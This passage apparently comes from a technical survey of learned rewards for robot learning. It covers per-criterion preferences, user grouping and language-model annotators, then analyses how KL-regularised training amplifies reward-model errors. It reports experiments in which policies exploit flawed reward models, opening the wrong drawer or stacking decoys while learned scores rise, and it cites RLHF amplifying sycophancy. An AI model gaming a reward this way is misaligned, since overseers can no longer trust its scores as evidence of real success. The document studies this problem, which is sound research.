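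The two assumptions give the same answer for complete rollouts from the same starting point, because the best possible total reward is the same for each and no reward remains to be earned at the end. Comparing complete rollouts therefore avoids most of this problem.

### One verdict for several criteria

Torne and colleagues do compare whole rollouts, but found that a single overall verdict still causes problems. In one task, a robot arm has a spatula for moving a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one rollout, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast.

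If the verdicts split evenly between two rollouts, the reward model learns to give them equal scores, as it would after a tie. Yet most people would probably agree about which rollout was cleaner and which handled the toast better.

Their method, Freeform Preference Learning, asks for a separate comparison on each criterion. An annotator can type "hygiene" and pick the better rollout on that count, then do the same for "speed" or "destroying the toast". The reward model receives the name of the criterion in a question, such as "What is the score for hygiene?", and outputs a score $r(\tau \mid l)$ for rollout $\tau$ on criterion $l$. For a pair of rollouts judged on $K$ criteria, the loss is

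$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\Big((2y_k - 1)\big[r(\tau_1 \mid l_k) - r(\tau_2 \mid l_k)\big]\Big)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the annotator prefers the first rollout on criterion $k$ and 0 if she prefers the second. The factor $2y_k - 1$ is therefore 1 or −1, and the formula is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied once per criterion. The model can score the spatula rollout higher on hygiene and lower on handling, and satisfy both labels. If the annotator calls the rollouts equal on some criterion, the researchers drop that label.

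A rollout's score is the sum of the scores at each moment, and each of those depends on everything the robot has done up to then. A single network handles every criterion, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing. For the toast, annotators made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, about five per pair. They used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed came up most often.

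The policy is reward-conditioned, like the table-setting policy described earlier, and receives a separate score for each criterion. The researchers rescale the scores so that the average recording gets 0 on every criterion. A user can then request a score of 2 on hygiene, for example.

| Task | Imitating demonstrations and successful rollouts | One verdict per pair, same pairs | One verdict per pair, more pairs | Separate criteria |
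|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate the toast | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average, including table setting | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

The method outperforms imitation, the next-best method, by 38 percentage points. Each result comes from only 20 attempts, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The cube task favours the method because it tests whether a user can request a particular bowl, which an overall verdict can't specify. Without that task, the method averages 73% and imitation 40%, a gap of 33 points.

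Annotators chose their own criteria only for the toast task. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three, so there is more evidence for judging criteria separately than for letting annotators choose them.

Some of the gain also comes from how the policy uses the scores. In a simulated task, a robot had to put bread and a can into the right containers, in the right order, without dropping them. Policies given separate scores succeeded 84% of the time. Success fell to 18% when the researchers used the same kind of reward model but weighted imitation by the average of its scores. A reward-conditioned policy trained on single overall verdicts reached 79%, within the margin of error of the 84% result. On this task, the training method mattered more than the extra detail in the labels.

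Separate scores can also let a robot combine qualities that never appeared together in its data, at least in one simple case. In another simulation, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When the researchers asked for fast placement on the right peg, the reward-conditioned policy trained on separate scores took about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for a policy trained on the same number of overall verdicts.

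Annotators gave each label about 1.85 times as fast with this method, because they watched each pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it. At five judgements per pair, though, each pair still takes about 2.7 times as long as it would with a single judgement.

The method also requires someone to choose target scores when the robot is running, including how much care and speed to ask for when the two conflict. The policy accepts only the criteria it was trained with. Annotators can't name a fault that the video hides, so separate criteria would not have helped them notice that the hand was only in front of the ball.

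### When users disagree

Judging hygiene and speed separately does not show which matters more, and users may disagree about that. They may also have opposite preferences on a single criterion. Suppose 60% of users want the small plate on the left, 40% want it on the right, and every user is certain of their preference. A reward model fitted to their pooled labels gives the left a reward advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. It would learn the same advantage if every user only slightly preferred the left. A policy that maximises this reward puts the plate on the left every time, so 40% of users get the arrangement they rejected.

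Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, tested a compromise between one reward for everybody and one for each person. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and learns a reward model for each group:

1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action, using everybody's recordings and no preference labels. Every reward model then builds on this network.
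2. The program assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels.
3. It retrains each group's reward model. Labels from the group's own users count fully, and labels from everyone else count 5%, which steadies the training of small groups.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 several times, it trains one policy per group with IQL, the offline method described earlier.

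The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 simulated users. Each user was a program that gave its own weights to three qualities, such as stability, energy efficiency and regular steps. It labelled single clips as good or bad. They measured satisfaction by using each user's weights to score the behaviour that user received.

With 50 or 100 labels per user, dividing users into three or five groups gave higher satisfaction than using a single shared reward or individual rewards. This was true on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users, and it largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

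The best choice depended on how many labels each user gave. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, grouping users did much better overall than individual rewards or a single shared reward when each user gave 10 to 50 labels. At 500 labels each, individual rewards gave the highest average satisfaction. The shared reward did surprisingly well for the least satisfied users when labels were scarce, but its results for them dropped sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user.

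A shared reward is therefore a reasonable choice when each person can give only a little feedback. It also gives a manufacturer only one policy to test. Kim and colleagues point out that powered leg exoskeletons for medical use in the United States need software validation and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every wearer. Individual rewards become easier to justify as feedback accumulates. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per judgement for short clips, so 500 labels would take 25 to 42 minutes at that rate. Judging whole attempts at setting a table would take far longer.

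Real users may be harder to sort than these simulated ones, who all cared about the same three measurable qualities. Some people might prefer slow, careful movement but disagree about where the robot should put the cup.

A user could also tell the robot what she wants. To test this, *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark of 312 household tasks with added preferences, such as avoiding a particular area of the table or picking up a mug by its handle. The benchmark measures task success separately from preference satisfaction, which is scored from 0 to 1 for each attempt and counts only if the task succeeds.

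They tested six existing robot policies. The table shows the best of these, π0.5, before any training on preferences:

| Type of preference | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| How the arm moves | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| How it performs a skill, such as gripping | 100% | 25.0% |
| Which object or place suits the user | 19.1% | 19.1% |

On the first two types, the robot nearly always completed the task but mostly ignored how the user wanted it done. A reward based only on task success would have scored it close to the maximum.

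Training on demonstrations that followed the preferences raised overall satisfaction to 82.5%. But in room layouts not used in training, satisfaction was only 28.4% and task success fell to 37.5%. When Li and colleagues trained a policy on two preferences separately and then asked for both at once, it satisfied them only 25% of the time. These results show that stating a preference clearly is not enough to make a robot follow it, but they don't measure errors in a learned reward, because the policies learned from demonstrations.

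### Language models as annotators

If people can describe what they want in words, a language model could compare rollouts for them. Jian, Wei and colleagues trained a four-legged robot this way in *LAPP*. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a written description of the behaviour they wanted and recorded data from pairs of rollouts, such as body speed, tilt and which feet were touching the ground. The language model picked the better rollout in each pair, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices, assuming that 15% of them were random to allow for mistakes.

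The labels for a full training run cost about $2.50 to $3. They also arrive quickly enough for the program to keep requesting labels for the robot's latest behaviour, which would soon tire a human annotator.

A robot trained to take quick steps took 4.54 per second, one trained to take slow steps took 1.67, and one trained without these labels took 2.78. Policies trained in simulation also worked on a real four-legged robot, which trotted or bounded as instructed.

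A language model that reads a list of measurements also has limited information. Measurements can show details that are hard to see in a video, such as whether two feet land at exactly the same moment. But the researchers choose which measurements to include, and anything they leave out can't influence the labels.

Jian and colleagues add the learned reward to a hand-written one that already teaches the robot to walk. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, tried a version of this method without the hand-written reward, and the robot failed to learn a useful policy. Their own method, which needs no hand-written reward, prompts a language model separately about speed, stability and smoothness, much as Torne and colleagues ask people about separate criteria.

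They checked the language model's answers on 100 pairs of rollouts against a reward formula that an expert had written:

| What they asked the language model | Agreement with the expert's formula |
|---|---|
| Which rollout is better overall? | 63% |
| Which follows the requested speed better? | 88% |
| Which is more stable? | 76% |
| Which is smoother? | 98% |

The two sets of results are not fully comparable, because the overall answers had to match the whole formula, while the separate answers only had to match the relevant part of it. Still, policies trained on the separate answers matched or outperformed those trained on the expert's formula on four kinds of simulated terrain. The language model judges each criterion, and Chen and colleagues then combine the three scores using weights they set by hand, such as 0.1 for smoothness on flat ground and 0.25 on stairs.

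In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare videos of a simulated robot arm, using rules instead of collected human preferences to decide which video was better. For a given task, an expert execution beats one that stops halfway, which beats random movement. If the instruction is to open a drawer, even random movement in the drawer task beats an expert execution of another task.

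On five tasks outside its training data, the model's labels matched those computed from the simulator's reward 97.4% of the time. Policies trained on the model's labels did slightly better on average than policies trained on the simulator's. With one training method, for example, they succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for policies trained on the simulator's labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward may describe the goal poorly in some of these tasks.

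The 97.4% measures how well the model recognises progress on a task. Someone who wants the drawer closed quietly has no influence on these labels, because the rules rank a finished attempt above a half-finished one regardless of noise. In *LAPP*, the labels follow the engineers' instructions, and the prompt also leaves the language model to determine which qualities matter most at each stage of training. *MAPL* measures accuracy against an expert's formula.

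A user could get a personal reward by writing her own instructions for such a model, which might take much less effort than providing 500 labels. She would still need to judge some pairs herself and compare her answers with the model's to check whether it applies her instructions as she intended.

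## How training a policy amplifies reward errors

A reward model that overrates one kind of mistake does little damage while it only scores recordings. It does more damage in training, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common whether or not the score is accurate. Gleave and colleagues' bound, described earlier, doesn't explain why training would push a policy towards steps that are rare in the reward model's data. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, a short calculation explains why and predicts which mistakes will become more common.

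### How the penalty reweights rollouts

Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces rollout $\tau$, and let $R(\tau)$ be the learned reward for the whole rollout. Suppose that training can choose any new probabilities $p(\tau)$. It maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,R(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau p(\tau) \log \frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}$$

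The step-by-step penalties described earlier for PPO add up to this penalty, because the physics of a sliding plate is the same under both policies and so cancels out of the ratio.

To find the best probabilities, move a tiny amount of probability from rollout $b$ to rollout $a$. For each unit moved, the average reward changes by $R(a) - R(b)$, and the penalty changes by

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right]$$

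At the optimum no such move helps, so the two changes are equal for every pair of rollouts. That can only happen if $\log(p/p_0)$ equals $R/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau p_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore multiplies the initial policy's probability of each rollout by $e^{R/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $p = p^*$.

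According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov derived the formula in control theory in 2005 and 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret it as an update of beliefs in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), with the initial policy as the starting belief and the reward as evidence.

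The update magnifies errors in the reward. If a reward model overrates some rollouts by 0.3, they become $e^{0.3/\beta}$ times as likely as they should be, relative to correctly scored rollouts. That factor is 1.8 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Rare behaviour can become common in the same way. Suppose one rollout in a thousand scores 0.95 by mistake and all the others score 0.4. Rollouts with the mistaken score will make up about 20% of the new policy's rollouts if $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 98% if $\beta$ is 0.05.

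A very large $\beta$ leaves the initial policy unchanged. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring rollouts remain. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that these are still limited to rollouts the initial policy could produce. The ratio $1/\beta$ therefore measures how strongly training optimises the reward.

Real training only approximates this. A policy chooses the robot's actions but can't fully control their results, such as whether a plate slips. Its network may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches them. Training can also produce movements that the initial policy would almost never have made, whereas the formula only changes how common existing movements are.

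### Which mistakes become more common

Rollouts fall into kinds, such as successes and particular sorts of failure. If $p_0(c)$ is the share of kind $c$ before training, its share afterwards is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}$$

where $M_c$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over rollouts of that kind and $M$ is the average over all rollouts. When optimisation is weak, $R/\beta$ is small and $e^{R/\beta}$ is close to $1 + R/\beta$. The formula then becomes

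$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar R_c - \bar R}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar R_c$ is the mean reward of kind $c$ and $\bar R$ is the mean over all rollouts. A kind of failure becomes more common if it scores above the overall mean, even if successes score higher still.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They also give an exact version for any strength of optimisation. If a behaviour makes up a share $p$ of the initial outputs, its share changes by

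$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{M}$$

where $M_1$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over outputs with the behaviour and $M_0$ the average over outputs without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the initial policy almost never shows the behaviour, so under weak optimisation a rare fault gains few percentage points at first.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* tests this on a simulated robot arm instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A *wrong-object failure* is a rollout in which the robot fails the task and performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. Here, a failed rollout counts as one if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

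The initial policy is a diffusion policy that imitates demonstrations. The reward is the probability of task success that Robometer estimates after the last of eight video frames. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The reward averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all rollouts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures.

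Suppose that every rollout of a kind receives exactly that kind's average reward, and set $1/\beta$ to 2. The formula gives:

| Kind of rollout | Share before | Mean reward | Multiplier $e^{2R}$ | Calculated share after | Measured share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

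Training makes both successes and wrong-object failures more common because both score far above the other failures, which make up most of the policy's behaviour. Training with Robometer's rewards can therefore make the robot open the wrong drawer more often, even when Robometer ranks successes slightly higher.

This calculation leaves out the variation in scores within each kind of rollout, and the strength of 2 is only an illustration, so the close match with the measured shares is not a test of the formula. The direction of the change is a better test, because both kinds grow for any small value of $1/\beta$.

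Averaged over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 practice attempts. PPO adjusted all 252 million weights of the denoising network but limited the size of each update, so the amount of training had roughly the same effect as $1/\beta$.

In a more careful calculation, the researchers reweighted each of the 512 initial rollouts by its own score and chose $\beta$ so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, including three they added as a repetition, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The prediction for wrong-object failures was too low, perhaps because training taught the arm new ways of reaching the upper drawer.

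### Evidence that the reward is responsible

More training might make an arm pull harder on every drawer, whatever the reward. To rule this out, the researchers trained the same initial policy on the simulator's true reward, which is the distance the middle drawer is open at the end, divided by 54 mm. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, as well as Robometer's published recipe (described earlier), which ends the episode when the model detects success.

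| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Training on true completion raised success at least as much as training on Robometer did, and changed wrong-object failures only slightly, within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in each of the five Robometer runs, while the change in the completion runs ranged from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.1. Over all eight runs with each reward, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with true completion (95% interval about 5 to 12).

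The policies trained on the two rewards also ended up about equally far from the initial policy in KL divergence, so distance does not explain the difference.

The recipe probably did poorly because of its test for success. In a related set of drawer rollouts, the test fired on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. If the robot stops when the test fires, many attempts would end with the wrong drawer open and a reward for finishing.

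Counting only wrong-object failures understates the problem, because the arm can open both drawers and still succeed. The share of all rollouts in which the arm pulled the upper drawer at least 20 mm further out rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer as the reward, compared with 5.0 points with true completion.

Another experiment shows where the new wrong-object failures came from. The researchers took a second initial policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards, and tested it on 512 starting conditions before and after each of five further runs with Robometer. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Across the 2,560 pairs of rollouts:

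| Before training | After training | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Other failure | Success | 302 |
| Other failure | Wrong-object failure | 189 |
| Success | Wrong-object failure | 45 |
| Wrong-object failure | Success | 50 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both became more common, with almost no net shift from one to the other. They mainly replaced attempts that had achieved little, as the formula predicts when most failures have low scores.

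### Which rollouts compete with each other

For the drawer, the relevant comparison is with the average of all rollouts, because opening the wrong drawer can replace any other outcome. That is not true of every task. In a second simulated task, the arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the target cube and half the decoy. Its choice of cube depends mostly on position and only slightly on colour.

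Swapping the two cubes therefore largely swaps which one the arm stacks. A robot that takes more cubes from one position takes fewer from the other, so stacking the decoy competes with stacking the target, and the result depends on which of the two scores higher.

When the decoy is almost the same red as the target, Robometer gives higher rewards for stacking the cube from the second position. With the target in the first position, the average reward is 0.55 for stacking the target and 0.67 for stacking the decoy. With the cubes swapped, it is 0.73 for the target and 0.52 for the decoy. Before training, the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase only when the decoy was in the second position.

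They also predicted the result of training on near-red and blue decoys together, with the target always in the first position. Robometer distinguishes red from blue well enough to strongly favour the target over a blue decoy. The policy chooses the same position for both decoys, so its preference depends on their combined scores, which favour the target's position.

| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted change | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
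|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held, each in three training runs with Robometer. In the two arrangements where decoy stacks disappeared, success rose to 88% and 84%. Training on the true reward removed decoy stacks in every arrangement, including the one where training with Robometer more than tripled them.

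These results support the part of the theory about competition, which is easy to get wrong. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks disappeared even though they scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts. Comparing them with that average, as for the drawer, would have predicted an increase. In the mixed arrangement, the target's share of stacks rose by 52 points, whereas applying the formula to each decoy colour separately would have predicted a fall when the decoy was near-red.

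An engineer therefore has to know how the initial policy makes its choices and how the reward model scores them. The researchers worked this out from 512 rollouts of the initial policy. On a cluttered table with a dozen objects, it may be much harder to tell which rollouts compete.

### The same failure on a physical arm

The researchers next built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and tested the drawer policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3, a robot arm common in laboratories. The policies were the initial policy, three trained on Robometer and three trained on true completion. Each of the 120 rounds included one attempt by the initial policy, one by a Robometer policy and one by a completion policy, in random order.

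| Policy | Trials | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer made the real arm open the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as it did under the completion policies, a difference of 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25). Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each completion policy did so in 3 to 5. The researchers had chosen this comparison before the first trial.

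The differences in success are less certain. The completion policies' success rate was 2.5 points higher than the Robometer policies', well within the margin of error. Someone who counted only successes could easily conclude that the two rewards were equally good.

Robometer makes the same error on real video. On recordings of the initial policy's 120 trials, it scored wrong-object failures higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34). The average across all trials was 0.10.

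All the training took place in simulation, so the experiment shows that a bad habit learned there carries over to a real robot, but not how fast the habit would develop if the real arm practised with rewards from its own camera. *Robometer* comes closer to that case. In the bowl task described earlier, the real arm improved even though RoboReward-4B often rewarded it for picking up the wrong object, so there too a rising success rate did not rule out a serious reward error.

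### When success itself falls

Under weak optimisation, success can rise along with the failure. Stronger optimisation can reverse the gain if the failure has the highest scores. The second initial policy shows how. It started with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures, and Robometer scored them in the wrong order, at 0.63 and 0.70. The overall mean was 0.34, so other failures averaged about 0.13. With the same simplification as before, the formula gives:

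| Strength $1/\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 30 | 15% | 85% | 0% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Early in training, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as they replace low-scoring failures. Once few low-scoring failures remain, wrong-object failures can become more common only by replacing successes. In this pattern, called overoptimisation, the learned reward rises throughout training, but the true success rate peaks and then declines.

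The average reward for each kind of outcome doesn't reliably predict which kind strong optimisation will favour, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose all successes score 0.64, while 95% of wrong-object failures score 0.5 and the other 5% score 0.95. Wrong-object failures have the lower average, about 0.52. At a strength of 2, the formula multiplies successes by a larger factor than wrong-object failures. At a strength of 20, the factor for wrong-object failures is about 25 times the factor for successes. Shapira and colleagues point out that in language models, too, a few very high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

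Among 20,992 rollouts from the second initial policy and its trained versions, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were failures involving the wrong drawer.

To study strong optimisation, the researchers froze the second initial policy and trained only a small selector, much as DSRL trains a small network to choose the starting noise. The selector picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences at the start of each attempt. After the selector was trained on Robometer, its choices were about as concentrated as an even choice among three sequences. The next table shows two runs that used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with those of others in its group, and a KL penalty for moving away from an even choice among all 24. Each policy made 64 test attempts.

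| | Run 1: before | Run 1: after | Run 2: before | Run 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Robometer score | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Successes | 12 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong-object failures | 8 | 54 | 14 | 53 |

Successes clearly fell in the first run, but the drop in the second could be due to chance. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in both. Selectors trained on true completion reached 54 and 58 successes, so the frozen policy was capable of much better. Those selectors had Robometer scores of only about 0.6, so a buyer comparing policies by learned reward would choose the ones that open the wrong drawer.

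The problem also appears with LIV, an older reward model that measures how well the final camera image matches the instruction. On the stacking task with a blue decoy, four selectors trained on LIV earned higher LIV scores, but their successes fell from 15–24 out of 64 to 2–6. Selectors trained on the true reward reached 51–63 successes, while their LIV scores fell.

The researchers evaluated these selectors in 29 settings, each a drawer run or a stacking run with one decoy colour. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of them, and in none of the six drawer runs with LIV.

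The exponential formula ranked the settings well. The researchers could apply it in 26 settings. They estimated the score and outcomes of each noise sequence from attempts by other selectors, then set $1/\beta$ to match the measured gain in reward. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success, where 1 is a perfect ranking. These predictions used the reward gain, which an engineer would not know before training.

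### Policies that seldom succeed to begin with

An initial policy that almost never completes its task is especially vulnerable to these errors. If two kinds of rollout have the same score, the formula preserves the ratio of their frequencies. Suppose an arm assembles a nut in one of 1,000 initial attempts and picks it up without assembling it in 50, and the reward model gives both outcomes a perfect score. Even if training eliminates every low-scoring attempt, the arm will still fail to assemble the nut about 98% of the time.

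Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found a similar failure on a simulated nut-assembly task. They trained a policy using only the outputs of a general vision-language model that had not been adapted to the task. The model often marked the task as complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five runs, the policy collected more and more learned reward but never completed the task.

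In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, starting from random movements. They compared the highest progress score each reward model gave with the best true reward the robot achieved. When OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini models supplied the reward, failures usually combined high progress scores with low true reward. With the researchers' own reward model, also called SOLE-R1, the progress scores in failures were more often low too. In those cases, the scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn the task, and the robot had not found a way to exploit the reward model.

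A robot with low scores and no success may need a more informative reward or more practice, whereas a robot with high scores and no success will probably get worse with more practice. SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, while GPT-5 did so on 7. When Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1 without realistic failures, more of its errors were high scores for objects that were only near their goals.

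### Why gentler training only slows the problem

Increasing $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and reduces the growth of wrong-object failures. But it also reduces the growth of success. Under weak optimisation, the change in each kind's share is

$$\frac{p_0(c)\,(\bar R_c - \bar R)}{\beta}$$

so $\beta$ cancels out when one change is divided by the other. For the first drawer policy, the averages imply about 7 extra points of wrong-object failures for every 10 points of success. A gentler setting moves the policy less far along the same path.

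The KL penalty can't steer the policy toward the right drawer because it measures only how much the policy's probabilities have changed, and learning to open the right drawer changes them too.

*CriticHack* gives measurements from successive stages of training on Robometer, starting from the second initial policy and averaged over five runs:

| Training rounds | KL divergence per decision | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
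|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures increased at every stage, by between 4 and 7 points for every 10-point gain in success. Stopping after ten rounds would have prevented most of this increase, but also most of the gain in success. The researchers did not repeat the training with different penalty weights, so this evidence comes from comparing policies at different points in the same training runs.

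Gentler training can still keep a policy out of the range where success falls, and a user who considers a wrong-object failure much worse than an ordinary one might accept a smaller gain. But the researchers got the improvement without the extra failures only by changing the reward, either to true completion or to a version of Robometer's score computed from re-rendered video frames.

### What the drawer and the cubes leave unshown

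The experiments that train the whole denoising network cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and the main test on a physical arm covers only the drawer. All of these experiments use diffusion policies built for a single task. General-purpose policies that follow many instructions may have different behaviors for training to amplify.

The experiments also study only one kind of mistake, which a simulator can detect by measuring how far each drawer has moved. They don't test whether training makes a robot rougher with plates or less hygienic with toast. The formula would apply to such mistakes, but its prediction would depend on how the reward model scores them and how often the initial policy makes them.

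The reward models also weren't trained on a user's own comparisons. A reward model fitted to a few hundred of one person's choices might make fewer mistakes about her drawer and more about everything else. The same mathematics applies wherever the reward came from, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

Finally, the initial policies were weak, with success rates of 17% and 23% on the drawer task. Weak policies produce many low-scoring failures, which lower the average reward and make wrong-object failures score well relative to it. If 90% of rollouts succeeded, 5% opened the wrong drawer and 5% failed in other ways, the average reward would be about 0.616, using the first drawer policy's scores. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, would be just below that average, so weak optimisation would make them slightly rarer.

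The same arithmetic suggests that, with enough further training, the first policy's wrong-object failures would peak at about 37% of rollouts and then decline. This assumes that every rollout gets the average score for its kind. If a few wrong-object failures score higher than any success, wrong-object failures could keep becoming more common. Training stopped after 40 rounds, when these failures had reached 25% of rollouts, so the experiments do not show which would happen.

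## How hard a robot can safely optimise a learned reward

Engineers control how strongly a robot optimises a learned reward by setting the number of training rounds, the weight of the KL penalty, or the number of candidate motions from which a program picks the best. In the drawer experiments, success was still rising when training stopped after 40 rounds, so the results don't show how much longer training could have continued before success fell. Researchers first measured such limits systematically in language models.

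### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then fitted other reward models, most of them much smaller, to those labels. They optimised against the fitted models with PPO and with best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

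They measured the strength of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The gain in true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

In the first curve, $a$ sets how fast true reward rises at the start, and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. True reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

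Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That threshold doesn't apply to robots, since 325 pairs, each with several judgements, were enough to improve the Stanford table-setting policy.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports two findings that make KL divergence less useful as a safety limit. First, changing the weight of the KL penalty didn't change how much true reward a policy had at a given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Second, PPO increased KL divergence much more than best-of-N did for a similar change in reward, so a limit that suits one method may be far too loose or too tight for the other.

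How far to optimise should also depend on how many labels the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a ceiling on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the engineer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation can't raise the ceiling, so the limit on KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

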